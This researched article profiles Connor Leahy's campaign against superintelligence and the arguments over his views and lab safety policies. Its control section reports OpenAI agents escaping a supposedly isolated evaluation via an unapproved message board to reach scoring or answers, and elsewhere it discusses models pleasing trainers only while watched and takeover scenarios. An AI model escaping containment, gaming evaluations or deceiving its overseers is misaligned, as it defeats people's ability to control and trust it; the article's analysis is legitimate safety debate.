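# Connor Leahy's public campaign to stop the development of superintelligence, 2024 to 2025

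## Who is Connor Leahy, and how did a researcher become a campaigner?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who spent much of 2024 and 2025 arguing in public that governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, an online research collective that trained some of the first large open-source language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. From 2022 he ran Conjecture, a London company that worked on AI safety, and in 2026 he left it for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence.

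Leahy's argument involves two levels of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In December 2025, Leahy told Canadian MPs that superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and able to act beyond human control. He treats AGI as the step before superintelligence. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Leahy worked for several years on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The prohibition he wants would not stop all AI, but it would last longer than a fixed-length pause.

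### From GPT-2 to open models

In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and at first held back the full version. Leahy, then an undergraduate, built a training set-up in his dormitory room and announced in June that he had replicated it, but his model fell short of the original. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a June 2023 post by two anonymous critics on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where much of the AI safety field debates, compared the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Leahy's model scored 43.79, worse than both the full GPT-2, at 18.34, and the smallest version, which had 117 million parameters and scored 29.41. Leahy had already acknowledged that his measuring code was faulty, that he had let training and test data mix, and that he had drawn his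 samples from a half-trained model. The critics still thought it a substantial piece of work for a student who had built the whole pipeline himself.

He also planned to publish the full model, but conversations with OpenAI and with Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped change his mind. He waited until November 2019, a week after OpenAI had released its own.

In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. That December the group published the Pile, 800 gigabytes of training text. It then released GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J-6B in June 2021 (at the time the largest open model of the GPT-3 type) and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Leahy defended the releases on safety grounds, arguing that some alignment research needs a large trained model and that few people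 outside the big companies had one. Other researchers used the models, and GPT-J became a common test subject in academic work on how models store facts.

Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, warned Leahy privately that an open-source collective like EleutherAI would be hard to control. Emad Mostaque then recruited much of the first team of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, from EleutherAI's chat server. Mostaque said in February 2023 that Eleuther had "basically split into two", with the people who worked on capabilities going to Stability and the alignment work to Conjecture.

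### Conjecture and Cognitive Emulation

Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture, a for-profit company with Leahy as chief executive, in late 2021 or March 2022; accounts differ. In 2022 it raised about $10 million, mostly from investors such as Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. In July 2022, five months after EleutherAI gave away a 20-billion-parameter model, Leahy published Conjecture's "infohazard policy", secrecy rules under which staff might not know what colleagues were working on and only Leahy could see everything.

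Conjecture's main research programme from late 2022 was Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm. The company's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set the goal of building "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", meaning AI that reasons in human-like steps, which people can follow and audit, and whose abilities stop at a level its builders can state in advance. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) illustrated the need for this with a notorious database, whose engineers are said to run millions of tests whenever they change one line because nobody understands how its thousands of settings interact. Neural networks are worse on this account, since developers grow them from data and have no lines of code to inspect or separate parts to test. In most engineering, systems that their builders don't understand soon break and cannot grow, but developers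 can make neural networks more capable by adding data and computing power, without understanding them any better. CoEm was meant to make capability depend on understanding again, by building software out of parts that people understand, with language models as components.

A less careful competitor will probably reach powerful AI before such a programme does. Readers saw this at once, and one asked under the LessWrong version of *Cognitive Emulation* whether the plan depended on "lawmakers understanding the alignment problem and banning everything that is end-to-end", meaning systems that learn a whole task as one opaque network. By December 2024 the answer was close to yes, because the research only made sense if somebody won the political argument. Leahy and Alfour wrote that their roadmap assumed a choice "to not go straight for ASI", and they referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's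 policy plan, for how to secure that choice.

### The turn to campaigning

Leahy had begun making the political argument well before then. In March 2023 he gave a talk at MIT on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. He doubted that it would help make AGI safe and thought that by default it would probably do net harm. This criticism also applied to his own company's work, since Conjecture had focused particularly on interpretability until it switched to CoEm. Many of its interpretability researchers left after the switch.

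The same month, he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called on all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed the statement, but according to Conjecture, nobody in the leadership of those companies had signed the open letter.

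In June, Conjecture's leadership went further than either text, writing in their reply to the anonymous critics that anyone who wanted to curtail the race should "push for a ban on developing superintelligence" and oppose the organisations trying to build it. Leahy was still presenting the research alongside the warning, and that month he discussed both CoEm and extinction on Clearer Thinking's podcast *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). In the autumn he worked with ControlAI to press governments for a pause on AGI and wrote the essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" with Alfour. He also attended the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, which he had predicted would achieve little.

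Leahy's demand for a ban dates from 2023, and he spoke publicly much more over the next two years. PrometheusRoot's *Connor Leahy*, a profile on an anonymous website, lists his podcast appearances by year; the table adds his main writings and press appearances. "Beff Jezos" is the pseudonym of a leader of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

| Date | Appearance or text | Main audience |
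|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Article in *Time* on his proposal to regulate deepfakes first | General readers |
| 2024 | Two episodes of *Machine Learning Street Talk*, one a debate with Beff Jezos | People who work with AI |
| April 2024 | Article in *Fortune* on his case against letting technology companies police AI | Business readers |
| Late 2024 | *The Compendium*, with four co-authors | Non-technical readers |
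| 2 December 2024 | Conjecture's roadmap, with Alfour | Software developers, alignment researchers |
| 2025 | "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race", on *The Trajectory* | People interested in AI governance |
| 2025 | Interview on *Stop the World* | Defence and security specialists |
| 2025 | "Algorithmic Cancer", on *The Great Simplification* | Listeners concerned with energy and ecology |
| 2025 | "The Problem With The AI Apocalypse", on *The Problem With...* | General listeners |
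| December 2025 | Testimony to a committee of the House of Commons of Canada | Legislators |

The roadmap is the only technical document in the table. The table also understates how much Leahy spoke in public. By the end of 2024 he could point to dozens of hours of podcasts and to warnings on CNN, the BBC and Fox News. When a LessWrong reader held him to a two-year-old podcast remark about who was driving the AI race, he replied, "I think out-loud a lot, and I update a lot" (*All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*). That is a fair defence for a podcast guest, but it makes it harder to know which of his many statements to hold him to.

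### What critics in his own field objected to

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared his fears. The two anonymous critics of 2023 judged that EleutherAI had mostly failed at its safety aims and had sped up the race by helping to create Stability AI. They also worried that Conjecture would be under pressure to make a profit because many of its backers, as far as they knew, had little interest in alignment. About a third of the staff already worked on products, including a transcription tool called Verbalize. If a product succeeded, Conjecture would have to train cutting-edge models to keep up or pay a competitor to use theirs. The critics also counted how often Leahy had changed his mind on releasing models. They reported that one researcher remembered him saying he would tell investors the company was very interested in products when its real focus was safety. Outsiders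 cannot check that claim because the critics would not name their sources.

Conjecture's leadership called the draft "a hit piece" and said it blamed the wrong people. They argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, regardless of market pressure. The critics agreed that Conjecture had done far less to feed the race than OpenAI or Anthropic, but they still had concerns. In the comments under *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, one reader who had asked current or former staff believed that Conjecture had picked investors who understood its mission, while another thought it more reasonable to assume that venture capitalists want money.

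The complaint about the company is the weaker of the two, because a firm can sell transcription software and still want the ban on superintelligence that Leahy was asking for. The one about EleutherAI is harder to answer. EleutherAI's models stayed well behind the frontier, and Conjecture fairly pointed out that the balance of harms and benefits from releasing small models in those years was a close call. But the group's stated aim was to match the largest GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, and give the result to everyone. Leahy, who now wants governments to control who may build powerful AI, spent two years making it easier for anyone to start building it.

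In December 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different objection. Leahy and Alfour had posted Conjecture's roadmap there under the title *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, and Habryka wrote that it had "lost the plot of where the problems with AI come from". He had liked Conjecture's focus on the risk that AI would kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity, but the roadmap read to him as a rant against AI-generated art, with name-calling aimed at useful coding assistants.

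Leahy, plainly stung, replied that he and his co-authors had published more than 100 pages on extinction risk the month before, and that Habryka had not engaged with the argument. The roadmap was a technical agenda for reducing complexity. If people had designs for superintelligence simple enough to understand and predict completely, the technical half of the extinction problem would be solved, leaving only the governance half. Another reader guessed that Leahy was engaged in "a kind of political alliancebuilding" that grated on Habryka's sense of integrity.

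Both men had a point. The essay does say near the beginning that humanity is unlikely to survive being replaced by AI, which Habryka's summary leaves out. But it then goes on for pages about fake pictures of baby peacocks, social media addiction and the decline of the web, and it ends with an invitation to sign up for an alpha test of Conjecture's software. A reader with no background could easily take it for a start-up's manifesto.

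### From Conjecture to ControlAI

Leahy's plainest account of how he ranked research and politics came in the same comment thread. A reader had objected that careful engineering takes time nobody has, that no plan for a pause had dealt with enforcing one on Russia and China, and that Leahy would do more good by making the AGI that was already coming follow instructions. Leahy answered that CoEm was never a plan for building AGI, only for "bounding ourselves below that", and that good governance was mandatory as well. Unless something prevents reckless actors from building "doomsday machines", he wrote, everyone dies, and "All the technical alignment research in the world is irrelevant to this point." He meant that technical success by careful people would not stop reckless ones. He was not calling the research worthless, and he had published a research agenda that month.

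Fifteen months later, in March 2026, he acted on that ranking. He announced in an essay called "Conjecture: A Retrospective" that the company was closing and that he was joining ControlAI as its US Director.

Accounts differ on whether Leahy helped found ControlAI. In December 2024 he called it "our sister org" and said he worked with it frequently. He was an adviser there before 2026, so throughout 2024 and 2025 he was campaigning as the chief executive of a for-profit AI company. He now leads ControlAI's work in the United States, where the group briefs members of Congress and their staff and asks for a global ban on superintelligence.

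## Why did Leahy say superintelligence must not be built?

Leahy's case starts from how developers make AI and ends with who would be in charge afterwards. He made it at most length in late 2024. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium*, set it out in writing, and Leahy then talked it through for almost two hours in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). As a chain of premises, it runs like this:

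1. Developers grow modern AI by training it. They do not write it line by line.
2. No science of intelligence tells them in advance what a trained system will be able to do.
3. They are getting better at making AI capable much faster than they are getting better at controlling it.
4. Once AI can do AI research, it may improve faster than people can react.
5. A system that beats humans at science, business, persuasion and war, and that nobody controls, will decide the future.
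6. People may not recognise the first such system until it is too late to stop it.
7. A superintelligence will serve no owner, so nobody wins by building it first.

Leahy argued that an uncontrolled system would decide the future. That claim alone might justify only great caution, but he called for a ban because he also argued that people would notice too late and that the builder would lose along with everyone else.

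### Grown, not written

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Leahy described neural networks as "grown, not written". An automatic procedure adjusts a network's billions of numbers during training, and nobody can read the resulting program. He and Alfour wrote in their roadmap that it has no separate parts to test. An AI evaluation only gives the finished model some tasks and counts how many it gets right. A good score doesn't show what the model would do with a task nobody thought to include.

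Few people in the field dispute this, though Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, apparently does. The interviewer in Everlast AI's German-language video *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* cited him as saying that thousands of engineers know exactly how these systems work. Leahy answered that an oil executive would deny climate change too, which questions Huang's motives but is not evidence about neural networks. His better evidence was a remark he attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside the company's models.

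Leahy most regrets the lack of a theory that would let someone prove how intelligent a system must be to drive a car. The closest result he could name is about sorting. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison between two items at best halves the number of orders still possible. Any method that sorts by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows roughly as n log n. Four items have 24 possible orders, so they need at least five comparisons.

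Such a theory may be even further off than the example suggests. Leahy described the result as a minimum complexity for the program, but it is a minimum number of steps the program must take, not a measure of how clever the program has to be. A sorting program of a few lines can handle a list of any length. Leahy thought the real theory would take generations of mathematicians to develop.

Developers have scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that predict how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power. Leahy compared the developers to Victorian naturalists finding patterns in the sizes of insects. The formulas help a company decide how to spend its budget, but they don't predict how low the error must be before a model can drive a car.

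### Can developers control what they don't understand?

Leahy thinks a system with power over armies and governments would need a level of reliability that more feedback will never produce. He summed up the training method as "I hit it with a stick until it stops doing that". Feedback of this kind teaches a system to look good to whoever gives the rewards. His example was a dog that has already had breakfast from one owner and begs for another from the next one to wake up. That behavior is tolerable in a dog or a chatbot. When Gus Docker, who hosted the podcast, pointed out that flaws in GPT-4 had not stopped OpenAI from selling a useful product, Leahy agreed that the products were good and said he used them himself.

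Leahy said developers could work towards controlling superintelligence by trial and error if they shut everything down after each new model until they understood every neuron in it. Instead, in his view, they take the largest step they think they can get away with.

Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, thinks it would be enough to align AGI to follow instructions. He argues that this could be done with AGI built from language models, and that it asks much less of developers than putting the whole of human values into a machine. Leahy replied under his roadmap that this would not stop reckless developers. That reply concedes a lot, because if instruction-following works, a superintelligence does serve an owner, and the problem becomes who that owner is. Leahy's remarks about feedback are a stronger reply, because a system that has learned to please its trainers may follow instructions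 only while they can check.

Paul Christiano's view falls somewhere between Leahy's and Herd's. Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Leahy likened to a stick. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported in November that Christiano gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AI systems will solve this problem themselves while they are rapidly improving. Several approaches together might also do better than any one alone, so his view is less bleak than Leahy's, but it is still much less confident than Herd's proposal requires.

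The most telling recent evidence on control comes from OpenAI, where in July 2026 agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An independent evaluator, METR, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought were isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

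Leahy was soon telling the story himself. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026) summarised his version, in which an AI struggled with a test, decided it would be easier to steal the answers, and found two previously unknown software flaws in the process. According to METR, however, the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the evaluation was scored. Both versions support Leahy's argument about control, because hundreds of agents acted together to go past limits that OpenAI had set.

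The incident provides very little evidence about extinction. The agents pursued a narrow goal related to their test and stayed within human reach, whereas Leahy's argument requires a system that people cannot switch off. Even Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, describe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* groups of agents that started up, were wiped out and started again over the summer.

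### From human level to superintelligence

Leahy thinks of intelligence as a bundle of ordinary skills. He told Docker that running his company meant talking to people, reasoning about the economy, making decisions and writing things down. ChatGPT could already do many of these tasks, and he expected later systems to do the rest. The owner of an AGI could copy it onto millions of chips, where the copies would work without rest, run many times faster than a human researcher and instantly share whatever any of them learned. If the owner put them to work on AI research, they would build something better than themselves. Leahy expected superintelligence to follow in "six months or less".

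Docker was not sure that AI would get through the last stretch so easily. At 18 he had decided not to get a driving licence because self-driving cars seemed so close, and he thought the final per cent of reliability might delay AI agents as it had self-driving cars. Leahy replied that if a technology needs 100 units of progress and takes a century to make the first 3, the rest will take more than 3,000 years at a steady pace, but only about ten years if progress doubles every two years. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that progress keeps doubling and that the missing skills are similar to those AI already has.

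Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning pioneer of modern AI, denies the second assumption. In the 2024 conversation excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he argued that models which produce text one piece at a time are not the route to superhuman intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that he was still saying in January 2026 that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said there that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

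When critics say AI lacks some essential ingredient, Leahy usually answers that the ingredient is too vaguely defined for anyone to say it is missing. When Docker brought up agency, Leahy said the word meant nothing until someone turned it into something measurable, such as pursuing a goal over a longer period, and that AI was improving exponentially at that. Developments since then have mostly supported him. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that agents learned during 2025 to automate software tasks lasting hours, and that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a nation state.

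LeCun may be right that some other kind of system will reach human level first. That would affect when AI reaches that level more than it would affect Leahy's argument. Leahy was fairly sure that there are undiscovered algorithms ten, a thousand or even a million times more efficient than today's, and he thought a graduate student or an open-source group was more likely than a big company to find one.

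Leahy gave no calculation for the six-month figure, so it is less certain than it sounds. He also said that AI doing AI research was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for his belief that AGI was near. In the Everlast AI interview he allowed that self-improvement might be slow, in which case it would not yet be too late. If it is slow, people will have time to see what is happening and respond, and the case for banning superintelligence in advance is much weaker.

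### Who would decide the future?

On the podcast, Leahy told Docker to imagine that the entire US government was out to get him, and then to imagine it as a single mind, smarter than everyone on the planet. He asks people not to picture superintelligence as a cleverer chatbot. In the German-language interview, he said that trying to shut one down would be like trying to shut down Google, whose programs run on servers in many places and whose lawyers and security guards would stop anyone who tried. A superintelligence's owners would also want to keep it running, because it would be earning them a fortune in the early days.

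Once a superintelligence exists, people can shape the future only through it. Leahy defines alignment as the connection that makes the resulting world reflect human values. If that connection fails, people have about as much say in the future as chimpanzees in a zoo.

Leahy argues that a superintelligence whose aims differed from humans' would have reasons to get rid of them, because they take up land, food and energy and have nuclear weapons. He does not think it would hate anyone, and compares it to people who build a car park over ants they have nothing against. His interviewer raised the opposing view of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent AI scientist, that a superintelligence would have no interest in wiping people out and would spread into space. Leahy responded by repeating the ant comparison. This is the most speculative part of his argument, and neither man can cite a case that supports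 his prediction.

Leahy's case for a ban doesn't depend on AI causing extinction. He expects humans to lose control well before any extinction, and says they might survive for another year or another twenty. He compares their position to life under a dictator, who could turn out to be kind. Many people who doubt that AI would kill everyone would still refuse to give it the choice. Loss of control is therefore a much easier claim to defend, though Leahy and colleagues open *The Compendium* with extinction.

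### Why caution would not be enough

Leahy doubts that even a careful developer who planned to stop at the last safe moment would recognize it. He expects the takeoff, the period in which AI pulls rapidly ahead of people, to be more confusing than dramatic. Markets would behave oddly, new technologies would appear with no clear origin, and politics and social media would get stranger. A few people would guess correctly what was happening, but nobody would notice them amid the confusion. He pointed to the war in Ukraine, where propaganda and conflicting reports already keep ordinary people from learning what is going on. Taking a superintelligence off the market would not help either, because it would still exist on some private server.

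The OpenAI incident gives this some support. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside the company in May 2026, OpenAI gave a partial explanation at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that things had been much worse. But people did find out within months, and in some detail. Leahy's scenario requires a system that hides far better, or one that acts so fast that finding out within months would be too late.

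Leahy's last argument answers developers who say that somebody less careful will build superintelligence anyway. Supporters of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Leahy says this gets the payoffs wrong, because if China builds an uncontrolled superintelligence, everyone dies, and if America races too, "we just die marginally faster". He complained that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants America to win the race, had argued at length that AGI was coming and then simply assumed that people would muddle through on alignment.

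Leahy's claim that nobody wins the race to superintelligence holds only if he is right that nobody can control the system. If whoever builds it first has almost no chance of keeping control, coming first is worth nothing and racing only brings catastrophe sooner. If that chance is one half, coming first is enormously valuable, and each side has good reason to fear that the other will win. Both sides then face the dilemma again, with an even chance of catastrophe for everybody. Someone who accepts Herd's view of control therefore has no reason to accept Leahy's view of the race.

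The accelerationist Beff Jezos, whose real name is Guillaume Verdon, criticised Leahy's proposed remedy more than his claims about the danger. The two debated for three hours on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, released on 3 February 2024. Jezos argued for growth and adaptability and warned against too much legislation and centralised control. Leahy pressed him on whether society should ban any technology at all, and they discussed examples including leaded petrol and open-source designs for F-16 fighter jets.

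In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whose views are closer to Leahy's, wrote that the two men saw the world in surprisingly similar ways, with a few differences that changed the important decisions. He also wrote that Jezos switched between reasonable claims and much stronger ones, and that Jezos asked Leahy some excellent questions, many of which lack good answers.

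Leahy said that society has to limit competition and that the state's monopoly on force backs those limits. Jezos later presented this as a call for violence. Mowshowitz called that interpretation nonsense but thought Leahy's remark was a tactical mistake.

Leahy's answer to the worry about centralised control was inadequate. When the Everlast AI interviewer asked whether regulation would hand power to a few companies, he called this a huge problem that Western democracies had not solved. He wanted elected governments to hold the power and the companies to have no role as regulators. He said that giving everyone a superintelligence would no more solve the problem than giving everyone an atomic bomb, because even your own superintelligence would turn on you. This argument again assumes that nobody can control a superintelligence.

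### His dates and his odds

In an interview with Everlast AI, Leahy said that fast self-improvement would probably be the point of no return, and that this was quite possible within the next 18 months. The video's title drops these qualifications and has him saying that "we" have 18 months left. One index of interviews lists the video under 1 October 2025, but it must be from the summer of 2026, because Leahy discusses the US government's order taking Anthropic's Fable model off the market. *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) dates that order to 12 June 2026.

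| When he said it | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The "deadline" falls "in the next couple of years" | Two years have passed without a superintelligence |
| November 2024 | Superintelligence follows AGI within six months | Untested |
| Summer 2026 | Superintelligence is possible within five years, probably in the earlier half | Open until 2031 |
| Summer 2026 | The point of no return is quite possible within 18 months | Open until about the start of 2028 |
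| Summer 2026 | A chance of 10 to 20 per cent, then "maybe 10", that it is already too late even if all development stops | Nobody can check it |

Leahy's deadline of a couple of years was vague, and he never named a month. In November 2024 it fell around the end of 2026, but by the summer of 2026 he was giving a date about a year later. In a single answer, he put the chance that it is already too late at 30 or 40 per cent and then at 10, so the figure is best treated as an expression of his mood.

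He can also be imprecise about facts. In the same interview, he said the head of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, had reported that a new AI model hacked all of the agency's classified systems in hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) gave a narrower account, in which Mythos found weaknesses within hours during an authorised exercise. The official who described the exercise did not say that the model had exploited them in that time.

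Leahy's estimate of 18 months no longer looks eccentric. In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, said there was a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down.

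## What did he say was wrong with the AI companies and their safety policies?

Leahy thought some leaders of AI companies kept working towards superintelligence because they didn't believe it would be uncontrollable, while others suspected it would be and carried on anyway. He also rejected the industry's main safety promise, the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a company commits to adding specific safeguards, or to stopping, when its models reach set levels of dangerous capability.

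### Belief as well as profit

In a November 2024 interview with Leahy on the Future of Life Institute podcast, Gus Docker doubted that AI companies were much like tobacco companies. Tobacco firms want money, Docker said, while the people building AGI also seem to want a beautiful world for mankind. Leahy agreed and thought this made them more dangerous. *The Compendium* sorts the people driving the race to AGI into five overlapping groups, which Leahy described on the podcast.

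| Group | What Leahy says they want | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Utopists | To build AGI first and use it to create a perfect world | Anthropic, many people at OpenAI |
| Big Tech | Power | Microsoft, Google, Amazon |
| Accelerationists | More technology of every kind | Libertarians who think technology is always good |
| Zealots | For AI to replace humanity | Google's co-founder Larry Page, the AI scientists Rich Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber |
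| Opportunists | Money and influence | People who used to promote blockchain |

Leahy considered the utopists the biggest problem, because people who believe in a perfect future can justify almost anything that brings it sooner. By 2024, though, Big Tech was supplying most of the money and taking over. He would have welcomed that if he had thought AGI was far off, since companies that only want power behave predictably and governments can regulate them.

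Dario Amodei's own writing fits the first group well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry apart from money, though the financial incentive is also large. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

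Leahy also argued that anyone worried enough about AI would already have left the labs, so he learned nothing when the head of one sounded calm. That is a fair reason to discount a chief executive's reassurance, but the same reasoning applies to campaigners, since nobody who expected AI to go fine would spend years trying to ban it. Leahy told Docker that he didn't really depend on anyone for money, but he was running a venture-backed company at the time.

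### Stalling, and who should pay

In the same interview, Leahy said the companies were using the methods of the tobacco, asbestos and oil industries. He said they avoided answering their critics and called for more studies and committees, which gave them time to keep building before any law passed. "They want self-regulation," he said. "They want voluntary commitments." He compared their enthusiasm for testing AI models to a cigarette company asking for further evaluations of lung cancer in smokers. He said one lab might be slightly better than another, as Shell might be slightly better than Exxon, but he thought they were all using these methods.

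His main example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2015 that machine intelligence threatened humanity's survival. According to Leahy, Senator Richard Blumenthal read the line to Altman at a hearing and assumed it was about jobs, and Altman did not correct him.

Leahy had already used the oil comparison in April 2024, at a Fortune conference in London. Pringle (2024) reported the remark in *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to oil companies*, a headline stronger than his words. Leahy said that "it's not the responsibility of oil companies to solve climate change", and that governments should stop them from causing it, or at least make them pay to clean up. Likewise, he said AI companies "shouldn't even have to answer" questions about AI that concern the whole of society. He did hold them responsible for what they led customers to expect from products he called "super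 unreliable".

The comparison has a weakness. As Pringle pointed out, Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for safety tests before release and for licences above a certain level of capability. Leahy answered that no corporation really wants regulation, and that the companies hoped to write the technical standards themselves. He may be right, but this argument would let him dismiss any company's request for regulation.

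Leahy wanted the law on harm from misuse to apply to "developers, not just deployers or users", as he put it in a LessWrong comment that seems to date from 2023. On the podcast he listed harms to people who never chose to use AI, such as better scams and not knowing whether a stranger arguing with them online is a person. Blaming users does little about these harms, because the developer decides what a model can do before any user sees it.

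Leahy's harshest charge was that Anthropic, the funder Open Philanthropy and parts of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, were trying to deceive or frighten the US government into racing China for AGI. He likened their plan to Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which opponents feared would tempt the Soviet Union to strike before it was finished. He later wrote that American companies alone had stoked the race and that others had since joined it: "They got what they asked for." But he offered no evidence of deception, and the charge fits badly with his account of the utopists, because people who sincerely think the right side must build AGI first don't need to lie to say so.

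### How a responsible scaling policy works

According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an RSP specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR helped develop the idea, and even then it expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company defined levels of capability and matched each with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. Biological weapons show how this was meant to work:

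1. Anthropic names a dangerous capability, in this case being able to help somebody make a biological weapon.
2. Its staff test new models for that capability. They may first train a model further on similar tasks, so that a low score means it can't do them and not merely that it didn't try.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the ASL-3 safeguards apply. One of them covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because a thief could run the model without the company's filters. Criminals must be unlikely to succeed, and even a government must have to spend heavily.
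4. If the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic pauses development and deployment until they are.

### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

Five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, Leahy and Alfour (2023) attacked RSPs and their advocates in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They focused on honesty and said little about thresholds. Many people in AI safety, they claimed, privately thought that "in a saner world" all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, but publicly supported something milder to keep their influence. They called this lying. They complained that politicians now told them there was an acceptable way to keep scaling, or training larger and more capable models. They accused Paul Christiano, who had worked on the policies, of the "loudest silence", and said that anyone who agreed about the saner world could easily prove them wrong by writing it down.

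Christiano had more or less said so in a short piece the week before. He wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared, but that present risks were low enough for companies to continue if they had a good plan for noticing and reacting to danger. In a reply under the essay, he said he didn't think he had ever hidden his views.

Other readers disputed the word "lying". Under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, credited to Leahy and Gabe, one commenter wrote that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 without being dishonest. Another critic thought that well-made policies could bring the risk of catastrophe below 5 per cent if a regulator required them. Someone who thinks so isn't hiding a belief that only a halt would be enough.

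Leahy and Alfour were right that some advisers gave officials a milder message than they themselves believed, but Christiano was a poor example. One participant in the discussion admitted that AI policy advisers often talked to officials about biological weapons while worrying more about AI taking over. Another said he would press a button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years, though he saw little point in making everyone announce such views.

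By November 2024 Leahy was criticising voluntary commitments in general. His doubts about AI evaluations also applied to responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which rely on evaluations to detect when a model has crossed a capability threshold. "Evals are not tests", he told Docker. If evaluators miss a danger, the RSP doesn't trigger any safeguards against it.

Other critics objected more directly than Leahy did to companies governing themselves. One, replying to Christiano, wrote that Anthropic could keep scaling as long as its own staff and trustees judged the risk low enough. Another feared that policymakers would think too highly of RSPs. That critic would have been more sympathetic if supporters of RSPs had also said they would welcome a moratorium or a cap on computing power.

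### The case for conditional promises

Evan Hubinger had answered much of this earlier that October, in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He told readers at the start that he worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy. He thought a pause needed a condition for ending it, and that campaigners who had one in mind should get it written into an RSP. In his view, those who wanted a permanent stop could ask for thresholds that were practically impossible to meet.

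Hubinger expected conditional promises to win more agreement than a flat halt. He argued that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already have, so they will accept strict rules for models that don't exist yet. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can sign too, because they expect the rules never to apply. Once most companies have committed, governments have a clear role in dealing with the reckless companies that haven't. He wanted governments to make the policies compulsory and, if possible, stricter.

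He also believed that careful engineers could already measure reliably whether a model was *able* to do something dangerous, but conceded that nobody could yet test whether it *would*. He therefore thought RSPs should leave an explicit gap for models that might be capable of taking over. Companies would have to stop at that point until they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. This condition is much stricter than Leahy's description of RSPs suggests. It also depends on interpretability research, which Leahy doubted would make AGI safe.

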